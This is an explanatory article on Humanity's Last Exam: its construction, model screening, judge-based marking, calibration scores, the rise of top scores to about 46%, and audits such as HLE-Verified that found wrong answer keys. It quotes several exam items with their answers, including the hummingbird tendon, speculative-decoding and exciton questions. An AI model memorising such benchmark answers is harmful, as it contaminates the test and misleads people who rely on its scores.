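# Scale AI's March 2026 forecast that AI would soon max out Humanity's Last Exam

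## What Humanity's Last Exam is and how it is marked

In late March 2026 Calvin Zhang of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, said that AI models could reach full marks on Humanity's Last Exam within months or a year. The one-year limit runs out at the end of March 2027, so in early December 2026 the forecast is still open.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a public set of 2,500 short-answer and multiple-choice questions from more than a hundred academic subjects, most of them at graduate level or beyond. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built the exam and released it in January 2025. It tests large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*,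 published in the journal Nature a year later (2026), is the makers' fullest account of the exam. Its co-authors include the people who wrote the questions, nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

### Why the makers wanted a harder test

AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that they give to many models. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models all come so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. By 2024 most well-known benchmarks were saturated. The standard one for academic knowledge was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. By 2024 the leading models scored above 90% on it. The Center for AI Safety recalled in *Submit Your Toughest Questions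 for Humanity's Last Exam* that only a few years earlier, models had done no better on MMLU than random guessing.

Hendrycks, also a co-founder and the director of the Center for AI Safety, had seen this happen to MATH, a set of competition problems he released in 2021. In Scale AI's launch announcement, he recalled that the best model then scored below 10% and that few people predicted scores would pass 90% three years later. He declined to guess how long the new exam would last.

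According to an online encyclopedia entry, systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, Hendrycks traced the exam to a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought MMLU's questions were at undergraduate level and wanted problems that a world-class expert could do. The public call for questions followed in September 2024, days after OpenAI previewed o1, a model that spends extra computing time on reasoning before it answers. BusinessWorld's *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful technology* quotes Hendrycks as saying that o1 had "destroyed the most popular reasoning benchmarks".

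Hendrycks was an interested party. He advised Musk's AI company xAI, whose models would be among those tested, and he also advised Scale AI, as The New York Times noted in *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025). But the makers published the questions, answers and marking instructions, so anyone can rerun the test.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The call for questions went out on 16 September 2024. Scale AI's version of the call, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), offered successful contributors co-authorship of the paper and a chance at a share of $500,000 in prizes. The best 50 questions would earn $5,000 each and the next 500 would earn $500 each. The organisers wanted to find out when expert-level AI had arrived, according to Reuters' *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024). At first they planned to collect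 at least 1,000 questions by 1 November, the Deccan Herald (2024) reported.

Each question had to have one definite answer that specialists would accept and that a simple web search would not turn up. Contributors could draw on their own unpublished research. They had to supply a written solution, their name and their institution along with the answer. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

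Before a question could advance, several leading models of the time tried to answer it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read images and took every question. Two smaller or earlier versions of o1 took only the text-only questions. GPT-4o also marked the answers at this stage, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the preprint version of the Nature paper. A question that called for an exact answer advanced only if every model that took it got it wrong.

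The organisers allowed some slack for multiple-choice questions, since a model can guess the right answer. The Nature paper gives two versions of the rule. In the main text, the models must on average do worse than random guessing; in the Methods section, all but one must fail. For a text-only question with five options, the two rules give the same result, because one right answer among six models is 17% and chance is 20%. If the question includes a picture, only four models are tested, so one right answer is 25%, which passes the Methods rule but not the main-text one. Few questions can have been affected, but anyone who wants to reproduce the filter would have to know which rule the submission site applied.

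The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. These counts are not reliable evidence that the models of 2024 could already answer four-fifths of the questions experts gave them.

Authors could change a question that a model had answered correctly and try again. The organisers encouraged changes, such as adding more answer options, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The 70,000 attempts therefore probably include many versions of the same question.

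The remaining 13,000 questions went to human reviewers with a graduate degree in the relevant field, whom Scale AI had trained through Outlier, its platform for expert freelancers. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews. The reviewers scored it against a fixed rubric and sent the author comments, mainly to make the question tighter and easier to mark. This left about 6,000 candidates, which organisers and expert reviewers approved or rejected one by one in the second round.

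Reviewers did not fully check the answers in either round. Many questions were too specialised for a reviewer from the same broad field to confirm the solution quickly, and Phan and colleagues report that reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. They checked instead whether the question followed the guidelines. Later audits found that some wrong answers got through.

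The first release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI's announcement, and until 21 March 2025 the makers paid members of the public who reported serious errors in them. The makers also looked for questions that a web search could answer. If a model with a search tool got a question right and a model without one got it wrong, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. The search tools were those of early 2025 (versions of GPT-4o, and Perplexity's Sonar), so better search tools today may well answer questions that these could not.

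The makers finalized the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Before the clean-up, the public set had 2,700 questions according to that page, but 3,000 according to the launch announcement. The makers removed more questions than either difference suggests, because they replaced some of them from a reserve pool. Models scored about the same on the new version as on the old.

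The exam's makers also keep a held-out set of unpublished questions, similar in difficulty to the public ones. Anything on the open web can end up in a model's training data, and a model trained on a question may simply repeat the answer, a problem researchers call contamination. A much higher score on the public questions than on the private ones would suggest this had happened. After the launch, the makers received thousands of late submissions and built a second held-out set from them. Outsiders still mostly have to take the safeguard on trust, because Scale Labs publishes no scores on the private questions.

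### Why the first scores were close to zero

At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers had used the same four models to screen the questions. If every question a model can answer is removed from an exam, that model will score near zero however capable it is. A University of Sydney commentary (2026), published when the Nature paper came out, also linked the low first scores to the screening.

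The scores were not exactly zero, because language models answer with some randomness and can get a question right after failing it at the screening. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It fails about 900 of them at the screening, and those 900 go into the exam. When it takes the exam, it still has a one-in-ten chance on each question and gets about 90 right. Its score on those questions has risen from zero to 10%, although the model has not improved.

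Multiple-choice questions also make low scores harder to interpret. About 600 of the 2,500 questions have answer options, never fewer than five, so random guessing on those could yield up to 120 correct answers on average, or 4.8% of the exam. Three of the four launch scores are below that. The makers could have repeated the filter until the scores reached zero, but they chose to keep the questions that models still answered correctly. They warn in the Nature paper that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Luck on a second try cannot produce a rise of tens of points.

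One launch result suggests that the questions were difficult for the AI of the time in general, not only for the models that had screened them. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that took no part in the screening, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, hardly better than o1. If the filter had only selected questions that hit blind spots specific to the four American models used for screening, R1 should have scored much higher. This evidence is weak, because models that learn from much the same data tend to share blind spots.

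This kind of filter also tends to raise the share of wrong answers in the answer key. If an author supplied a wrong answer, a model that solved the problem correctly counted as having failed, so the question passed the filter as a hard one.

### What the questions ask

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, the humanities and social sciences together for 9%, chemistry for 7%, engineering for 4% and other subjects for the remaining 9%. The makers deliberately emphasized mathematics because they wanted problems that test reasoning useful in many fields. As a result, the overall score depends heavily on mathematics. Solving every mathematics problem would add 41 percentage points to a model's score, compared with 4 for solving every engineering problem.

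Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam. The rest require an exact answer, such as a number, a formula or a name. About 14% of all the questions include an image that the model has to understand.

The makers' most-used example is a question about hummingbirds. These birds have a small oval bone on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tissue that attaches one of the tail muscles. The question is how many paired tendons this bone supports, and the answer is a single number. General principles are little help, because one has to know the number already or know the anatomy well enough to work it out.

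A computer science question, by contrast, concerns a network of points joined by lines, with a counter at each end of one line. At each step, a randomly chosen counter jumps to a random neighbour of the point where the other counter sits. The candidate has to say for which of five families of networks this process always settles into a state where every possible placement of the counters is equally likely. This requires little specialist knowledge beyond the vocabulary, but the candidate has to find a proof, or at least the idea of one, and spot the counterexamples that rule out the tempting options.

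Other published samples ask for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and for the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms according to recent research on how medieval scholars pronounced Hebrew. The guidelines also allow questions about precise historical details, trivia and local customs, so "expert-level" is a rather loose label that covers obscure facts as well as hard problems. Each question can be settled with a short answer, so a machine can mark all 2,500.

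### How the answers become a score

Every model gets the same instructions, which are to give an explanation, then an answer, then its confidence in that answer from 0% to 100%. The explanation earns no credit, so a model gets full credit for a right answer even if its reasoning is bad, and none if a slip in the last line of a good argument makes its answer wrong.

A second AI model marks each response, because comparing the text letter by letter would miss correct answers written in a different form. For example, one half, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer, and two formulas can look different and still be equal. The marker is o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It receives the question, the response and the answer from the key, extracts the final answer from the response and decides whether the two answers match. It may accept a small margin of error in numerical problems, but it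 must mark the response wrong if it finds any ambiguity or inconsistency.

The instructions also forbid the judge to solve the problem itself or to argue for any answer other than the one in the key. This keeps the marking consistent and prevents the judge from introducing its own mistakes on problems that may be too hard for it, but it also means the judge cannot correct errors in the key. Scale Labs adds that a different judge or different instructions can shift the results slightly in borderline cases, such as how many decimal places are enough, and asks anyone who publishes a score to state which judge and instructions they used.

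The main result is accuracy, the share of questions that the judge marks correct. Scale Labs prints it with a 95% confidence interval, the range within which the score would probably fall if the makers drew a fresh set of questions of the same kind. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, the usual approximation puts the margin on either side at

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a model that answers half of the 2,500 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.01, or about two percentage points. The margin is smaller for scores closer to 0% or 100%, at about 1.1 points for a score of 8% and 0.9 points for a score of 95%.

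Scale Labs ranks one model above another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. Models scoring 46% and 48% would share a rank, but one scoring 51% would rank above one scoring 46%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which questions were included in the exam. It does not cover contamination or errors in the answer key, and a narrower interval does not mean there is less of either.

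The second published figure, calibration error, measures how far a model's stated confidence departs from how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about 70 of them are right. To compute the error, one sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The error is the square root of the average squared gap, with each group weighted by its size.

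Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a stated confidence of 90% and five with 40%. It gets one of the first five right, or 20%, which is a gap of 70 points. It gets two of the other five right, or 40%, so there is no gap. The squares of the gaps are 4,900 and 0, which average 2,450, and the square root of that gives a calibration error of about 49.5. Another model that also got three right, but stated 30% confidence every time, would have the same 30% accuracy and a calibration error of zero. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the first model's error is higher than the plain average of its gaps, which is 35.

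When the exam launched, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89%. Under 3% of its answers were correct, so an error that high is possible only if its stated confidence averaged more than 80%. The other models tested at launch did not do much better; o1's error was 83%. Part of each figure may come from how the exam is marked, because the judge records a confidence of 100% when a model doesn't give one.

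Calibration error can also fall because a model's accuracy rises, even if its stated confidence stays the same. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 82 percentage points when it gets 8% of the questions right, and zero when it gets 90% right. Scale Labs calls calibration an important measure but ranks models on its leaderboard by accuracy, so high confidence in wrong answers doesn't lower a model's rank.

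## January 2025 to March 2026: scores rise from 8% to 46%

On the final set of 2,500 questions, OpenAI's o1 got 199 right, the most of the four launch models that could take the whole exam. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, got 1,161 right.

The table below shows the rise on Scale Labs' leaderboard, where models answer without tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. It includes GPT-4o as a starting point, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro for comparison. The last column instead gives scores with tools. The score for Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web before it answers, is from McKenna (2025), *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*. The others are from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the technical summary published with that model.

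| Model | Release | Without tools, Scale AI's board (95% interval) | Calibration error | With tools, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2.72% ± 0.64 | 89% | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 7.96% ± 1.06 | 83% | – |
| Deep Research | February 2025 | – | – | 26.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20.32% ± 1.58 | 34% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 21.64% ± 1.61 | 72% | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.32% ± 1.70 | 50% | – |
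| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 37.52% ± 1.90 | 57% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.44% ± 1.86 | 46% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 46.44% ± 1.96 | 51% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 44.32% ± 1.95 | 38% | – |

Google released several versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and the table uses the date that Epoch AI's list of models gives for the June version. An earlier version probably scored the 18.81% that led Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), the leaderboard for the longer first version of the exam, on 10 April 2025. The next model on that leaderboard had 9.15%, so the record had doubled within three months of the launch.

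After that, the record rose unevenly, by five points between April and August 2025, 12 in the three months to November and nine in the three months after that. Most of these steps are too large to be chance. The exception is the step from o3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose confidence intervals overlap, and Scale's board of 7 August 2025 gave the two models the same rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also have overlapping confidence intervals, so two companies were tied for the lead at the time of the forecast.

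### Why some reports give 45.9%

Press reports on the forecast put the best score at 45.9%, but Scale AI's leaderboard now lists the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 46.44%. Both figures are Scale AI's. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article on the exam, which cites Scale AI, lists the model at 45.90% with a calibration error of 50%. By November 2026, the leaderboard showed the higher score and a calibration error of 51%. Scale AI must have rerun the model or regraded its answers in between, though the leaderboard's list of updates doesn't mention it.

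The first figure, 45.90%, seems to be off. Each of the 2,500 questions is worth 0.04 percentage points, so a model can score 45.88% or 45.92% but not 45.90%. Either someone rounded the number to one decimal place or the first run was missing a few answers.

The other hint comes from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks AI leaderboards. On 26 March 2026 it reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had taken first place on Scale's board within the past week, with 44.32%. A few days later The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had displaced Gemini 3 Pro, which was 6.8 points behind. GPT-5.4 Pro could not have taken first place if a 45.90% entry had been on the board. The newsletter may have missed the entry, or Scale may have taken it down for a while.

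The difference comes to 13 or 14 questions, which is well inside the margin of error and doesn't affect the forecast. Scores from different testers vary by more than that. Google reports 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, two points below Scale's figure. For Claude Opus 4.6, Google lists 40.0% and Scale 34.44%, probably in part because Google's figure is for the model's maximum reasoning setting. Texas A&M (2026) put the best models at around 40% to 50% in February 2026, a range that includes all of these scores except Scale's for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers agree that Gemini 3.1 Pro led at the end of February. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that runs the exam itself, also ranked it first among the models it tested.

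### Training models to reason before they answer

GPT-4o writes a short explanation and then its answer. A reasoning model such as o1 first writes out long working, in which it can try an approach, check the result, and start again if the result is wrong. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens the patterns of reasoning that led to correct answers. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam have short, checkable answers, and two-fifths of them are in mathematics, so they are close to the kind of problem on which this training works best.

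The effect is easiest to see in two models that OpenAI released in April 2025. In a comparison that Google DeepMind published that spring, GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, scored 5.4%, while the reasoning model o3 scored 20.3%.

Models from other companies show the same split, and size does not explain it. The Wikipedia copy lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, another April 2025 model without long reasoning, at 5.68%. It also quotes Scale AI's results on the text-only questions as of August 2025. A version of Kimi K2 that answers directly scored 4.68% on those questions. Kimi K2 is a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with roughly an eighth as many parameters, scored 15.48%.

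Further training of this kind could still raise scores. DeepSeek R1 scored 8.5% on the text-only questions at launch, and an updated version from May 2025 scored 14.04%.

This accounts well for the rise to about 20%, but less well for the rest. Every record-holder since then has been a reasoning model, so the rise from 20% to 46% must come from improving or scaling up the same method, or from stronger underlying models. Developers don't publish enough about their training to show how much each contributed.

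### More computation per question

Once a model reasons in writing, its developer can improve its answers without retraining it, by letting it write for longer or by having it make several attempts at once and combine them. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computation on each question, scored 31.64% on Scale's leaderboard, about six points more than GPT-5.

Google's models allow a similar comparison. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the highest score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, achieved by Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer than the standard model. That score never appeared on Scale's leaderboard. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, attributes Deep Think's recent gains to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's own figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its highest ordinary setting is 44.4%, so the extra reasoning seems to have added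 about four points. In both comparisons, the gain is useful but much smaller than the 26-point gap between o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a paper by the exam's makers, compares accuracy with answer length for six reasoning models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. It groups their answers by length in tokens, with each group covering answers up to twice as long as those in the group before. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling up to about 16,000 tokens (2¹⁴), then fell.

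On the rising part of the curve, each further improvement takes more tokens. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens improves accuracy about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes eight times as many extra tokens. The makers conclude from the falling part that a larger reasoning budget is not always best, and they suggest that future models should become more efficient as well as more accurate.

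I would not read too much into the fall, one might say, and there is a plain reason for caution: nobody assigned the lengths.

The models chose how long each answer ran, and a model tends to write most when it is stuck. The longest answers may be wrong because those questions were the hardest, in which case stopping the model at 16,000 tokens would not have helped. Testing this would require giving the same model the same questions under different length limits. The peak also comes from 2025 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro can write up to 64,000 tokens, and it scores best at its highest reasoning setting.

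### Scores with tools

Deep Research was the first system to show how much tools could add. It runs on a version of o3 and spends five to thirty minutes searching and reading before it answers. In February 2025 it scored 26.6%, when the best models without tools scored about 9%. OpenAI said the largest gains were in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics. Two months later o3 scored 20.3% without tools, so most of the apparent benefit of searching came from the underlying model. The comparison is rough because Deep Research was tested on the longer first version of the exam.

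A search can find how many tendons a hummingbird's tail bone supports, and a short program can work through more cases than a model could reliably handle in writing. A score with tools therefore measures both what a model knows and how well it can search and compute. The score also depends on which tools the tester allows and for how long. A model that can search may also find the exam's answers, so Google blocked certain sites during its tests.

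Google's summary gives scores under both conditions for five models:

| Model | Without tools | With search and code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2% | 49.0% | 15.8 |

Tools raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by more than twice as much as they raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so no fixed subtraction can convert a score with tools into one without. The ranking also changes, since Gemini 3.1 Pro leads without tools and Claude Opus 4.6 leads with them.

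Combining the two series would badly distort the history. The record score would appear to triple between January and February 2025 and then stay flat until the autumn, because GPT-5 without tools scored slightly lower in August than Deep Research had in February. Including Claude Opus 4.6's 53.1% would also raise the February 2026 record by almost seven points, even though that model was well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on Scale's leaderboard.

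### Confidence in wrong answers

Calibration error fell over the same period, from 83% for o1 to 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Higher accuracy alone can lower calibration error, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy is 38 points higher than o1's, while its calibration error is only 32 points lower. The accuracy gain could therefore account for the whole improvement, and these figures don't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was any less confident in its wrong answers.

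Comparing models of similar accuracy removes this effect. In mid-2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered about a fifth of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors were 34% and 72%. A model's average stated confidence cannot exceed the sum of its accuracy and its calibration error. For o3 that sum is 54%, so its stated confidence must often have been well below 100%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 94%, so its stated confidence could have been close to 100% on almost every question. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro show a smaller gap at almost the same accuracy, with calibration errors of 38% and 51%.

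Unlike the ranking, the calibration figures show how much warning a model gives before a wrong answer. They improved less steadily than accuracy did, and no later model in the first table matches o3's 34% from April 2025.

How much this matters for safety is open to dispute. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes an index of risky behaviour in which miscalibration on the exam is one of six tests. Scale Labs calls the high calibration errors at launch strong evidence of hallucination, the confident invention of false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. A model that always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero if all its answers were wrong and 100% if they were all right. The objection is sound, but neither extreme resembles the models on the leaderboard, whose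 calibration errors come mostly from overconfidence. The same paper raises a more practical problem, which is that the exam gives no credit for "I don't know". A developer who cares about the ranking therefore has good reason to make the model guess.

### Did developers train to the test?

In a University of Sydney commentary from January 2026, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter accuse AI developers of cramming for the exam. In their view, the rising scores show only that models have become better at the kinds of questions it contains. The accusation covers training a model on the exam's own questions, in which case its score means very little, and training it on other hard questions with short answers. The second practice does make the model better at such questions, including ones it has never seen, but the score may exaggerate how useful the model is for anything else.

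The first practice is certainly possible, because the questions and answers have been public since January 2025. The Nature paper lists models released after that date separately because their developers had access to both. Access alone did not produce high scores, however. Claude 4 Sonnet came out four months after the exam and scored 7.8%, about the same as o1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's developer could have used the answers for more than a year, but the model still got over half the questions wrong. A model that had memorised all the answers would have done far better, so any memorising must have been partial.

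Results on other tests also suggest that the rise was not peculiar to this exam. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require no expert knowledge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%. This is only indirect evidence, because developers compete on that leaderboard too.

The held-out set could settle most of the first charge, even if it is fairly small. With 500 private questions, the margin of error on the difference between a model's public and private scores would be about five points for a model scoring near 46%, which is small enough to reveal any large effect. This comparison would not detect the second practice, since training on similar questions would raise both scores.

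Scale AI has not published the comparison. In August 2025 its leaderboard carried a notice that it did not report any model's performance on the private questions, and the notice was still there in November 2026. The omission is more awkward because Scale sells data to AI developers and ranks some of their models. Without scores on the private questions, outsiders cannot tell how many of its 1,161 correct answers Gemini 3.1 Pro would have gotten if the public questions had never been released.

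## July 2025 to February 2026: audits find wrong answers in the key

A model earns a point on Humanity's Last Exam when its answer matches the answer key, even if the key is wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI tools for scientists, announced that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers. Andrew White, who wrote the announcement, rounded the figure to 30% in its title.

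FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the answers with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

The 29% covers answers that are "wrong or misleading", so the share that are plainly wrong may be lower. Published papers are also an imperfect standard for this exam, because contributors could base questions on their own unpublished work. Still, when a paper contradicts the key, whoever wrote the question should have to show that the key is right.

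### The makers' reply

The exam's makers responded in the methods section of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, where they dispute the size of FutureHouse's figure more than the existence of errors. A review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement with the key on about 18% of them. Several experts reviewed each question, and its author had a chance to respond. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%. The makers consider that method and result close to FutureHouse's.

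More than a quarter of the objections (7 of every 25) were dropped once other experts looked at the question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer. This is a good reason not to rely on one reviewer. Nearly one question in five was still in dispute after the fuller process, in which the question writers could defend their work. They know their questions best, but they also had prize money and co-authorship at stake.

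The makers add that some answers come from hands-on laboratory experience and can't easily be confirmed from the literature. That may well be true, but then outsiders can't confirm that those answers are right. The makers also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be correct without the options. This can explain only part of the disagreement, since three-quarters of the exam's questions aren't multiple-choice.

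The makers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the exam as a whole. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. Organisers, authors and students then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. Faulty questions in this first sample often had open-ended wording, relied on rounded numbers, or came from authors whose submissions reviewers had mostly rejected. The makers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam, then based the 15.4% estimate on a second sample of 200. Phan and colleagues report the same estimate in the preprint.

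With a sample of only 200, the standard margin of error is about five points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. The rate of disagreement may also differ from the rate of error, because a student who disagrees with the key may be mistaken, and a student who agrees may have made the same mistake as the question's author. The exam's makers say the rate is in line with other well-known benchmarks. That is a fair defence of their care in building the exam, but a model loses the same number of points to a wrong key however common wrong keys are elsewhere.

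### HLE-Verified: a check of all 2,500 questions

Both of these estimates are based on only part of the exam. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of it in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, so they had a stake in the exam's scores.

They began by testing whether each question was usable as it stood. Outside specialists separately judged the problem, the answer and the question writer's worked solution. Several leading AI models then attempted the question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Alibaba's own experts reviewed this evidence and accepted only the 668 questions in which they found nothing wrong with either the problem or the answer.

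The team then tried to repair faulty questions, but only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what the right answer is. Two outside teams independently proposed corrections to each question, AI models suggested others, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. Each repair had to change as little as possible and keep the question testing the same thing.

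| Outcome | Questions | Share of the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Left uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% figure includes more than wrong answers. Many repairs changed only the worked solution, which isn't scored. The uncertain questions are those the team could not settle, for example because the experts disagreed or because the question needed a kind of specialist the team didn't have. Most of the doubtful answers in engineering and the humanities were uncertain in this way rather than demonstrably wrong. When in doubt, the team excluded a question, because it preferred a shorter exam to one whose scores were distorted by bad questions.

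Zhai and colleagues sort the faults into 19 types: five in the problem, ten in the worked solution and four in the answer. An answer can be wrong, incomplete, too vague to check, or garbled in its notation. Wrong answers made up most of the answer faults in every subject they repaired, from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Faults in the problem varied more by subject. In computer science nearly all were formatting errors that changed the meaning, while in physics most were ambiguities.

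One of their examples is about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A small "draft" model proposes the next word, and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects it. The probability of accepting a word *t* is

min(1, *P*target(*t*) / *P*draft(*t*)).

The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both parts. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original key gave a rate below 1, because graphics chips can perform the same calculation in slightly different ways and get slightly different results. That hardware effect is real, but the question was about the algorithm, and a model that correctly answered 1 lost the point.

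One physics question concerned excitons. An exciton is an electron bound to the gap it left behind in a material. The original solution confused three different energies and got a negative value for one that has to be positive. The corrected value is 0.5 electronvolts, with binding energies of 2 electronvolts for the first level and 0.08 for the third. These binding energies fit the textbook formula for a two-dimensional material, in which level *n* has a binding energy of 0.5 / (*n* − ½)².

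A chemistry question had no solution because the molecular masses it gave for a cluster of three proteins and three lipids were inconsistent. The team corrected the masses, which made the question solvable.

### What the repairs did to scores

Zhai and colleagues gave the original and the repaired exam to eight models, using only the questions without images and averaging five attempts at each. Their results table covers seven of the models. "Repaired questions" are those whose problem or answer changed. The last column, calculated from the others, gives each model's score on the unchanged questions.

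| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after | Other questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
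| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

Every model's score rose, by roughly 8 to 11 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 on the repaired questions. Alibaba's own model gained 8.2 points on the whole exam, about as much as its rivals. The errors had lowered every model's score but hardly changed the ranking. A few of the gains quoted in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to about a point.

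The table also lets us estimate what share of the questions the team repaired, which the paper doesn't state. Only repaired questions can change a model's score, so that share is the gain on the whole exam divided by the gain on the repaired questions. For Gemini 3 Pro that is 7.8 divided by 29.9, or 26%, and most of the other models give almost the same result. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the problem or the answer that the team thought serious enough to correct. That is well above the makers' 15.4%, although some of the corrections were to wording that would not have led a careful reader to a wrong answer.

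AI models helped to find the faults and propose the repairs, so the new key may be biased towards answers that AI models tend to give. If so, part of the 30-to-40-point gain comes from that bias rather than from fixing wrong answers. The in-house experts made the final decisions, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since an expert who sees several models agree on an answer may be inclined to agree too.

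The repairs also reduced the measured overconfidence described in the previous section. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 70% to 28%. Apparently, some of their confident answers had been correct but marked wrong. Across the whole exam the improvement was smaller, from 45% to 36% for GPT-5.2, so most of the overconfidence remains.

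### How the filter lets wrong answers in

When a question's answer key is wrong, a model's correct answer counts as a failure. Even an easy question can then pass the makers' filter, unless a model happens to make the same mistake as the question's author.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have a wrong key, and the models can solve 80% of the questions. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps practically all of the 50 faulty ones. The filter alone has raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 21% (50 out of 240).

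In general, if a share *e* of the submissions have a wrong key and a share *h* of the sound ones are too hard for the models, the share of wrong keys after the filter is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*h*).

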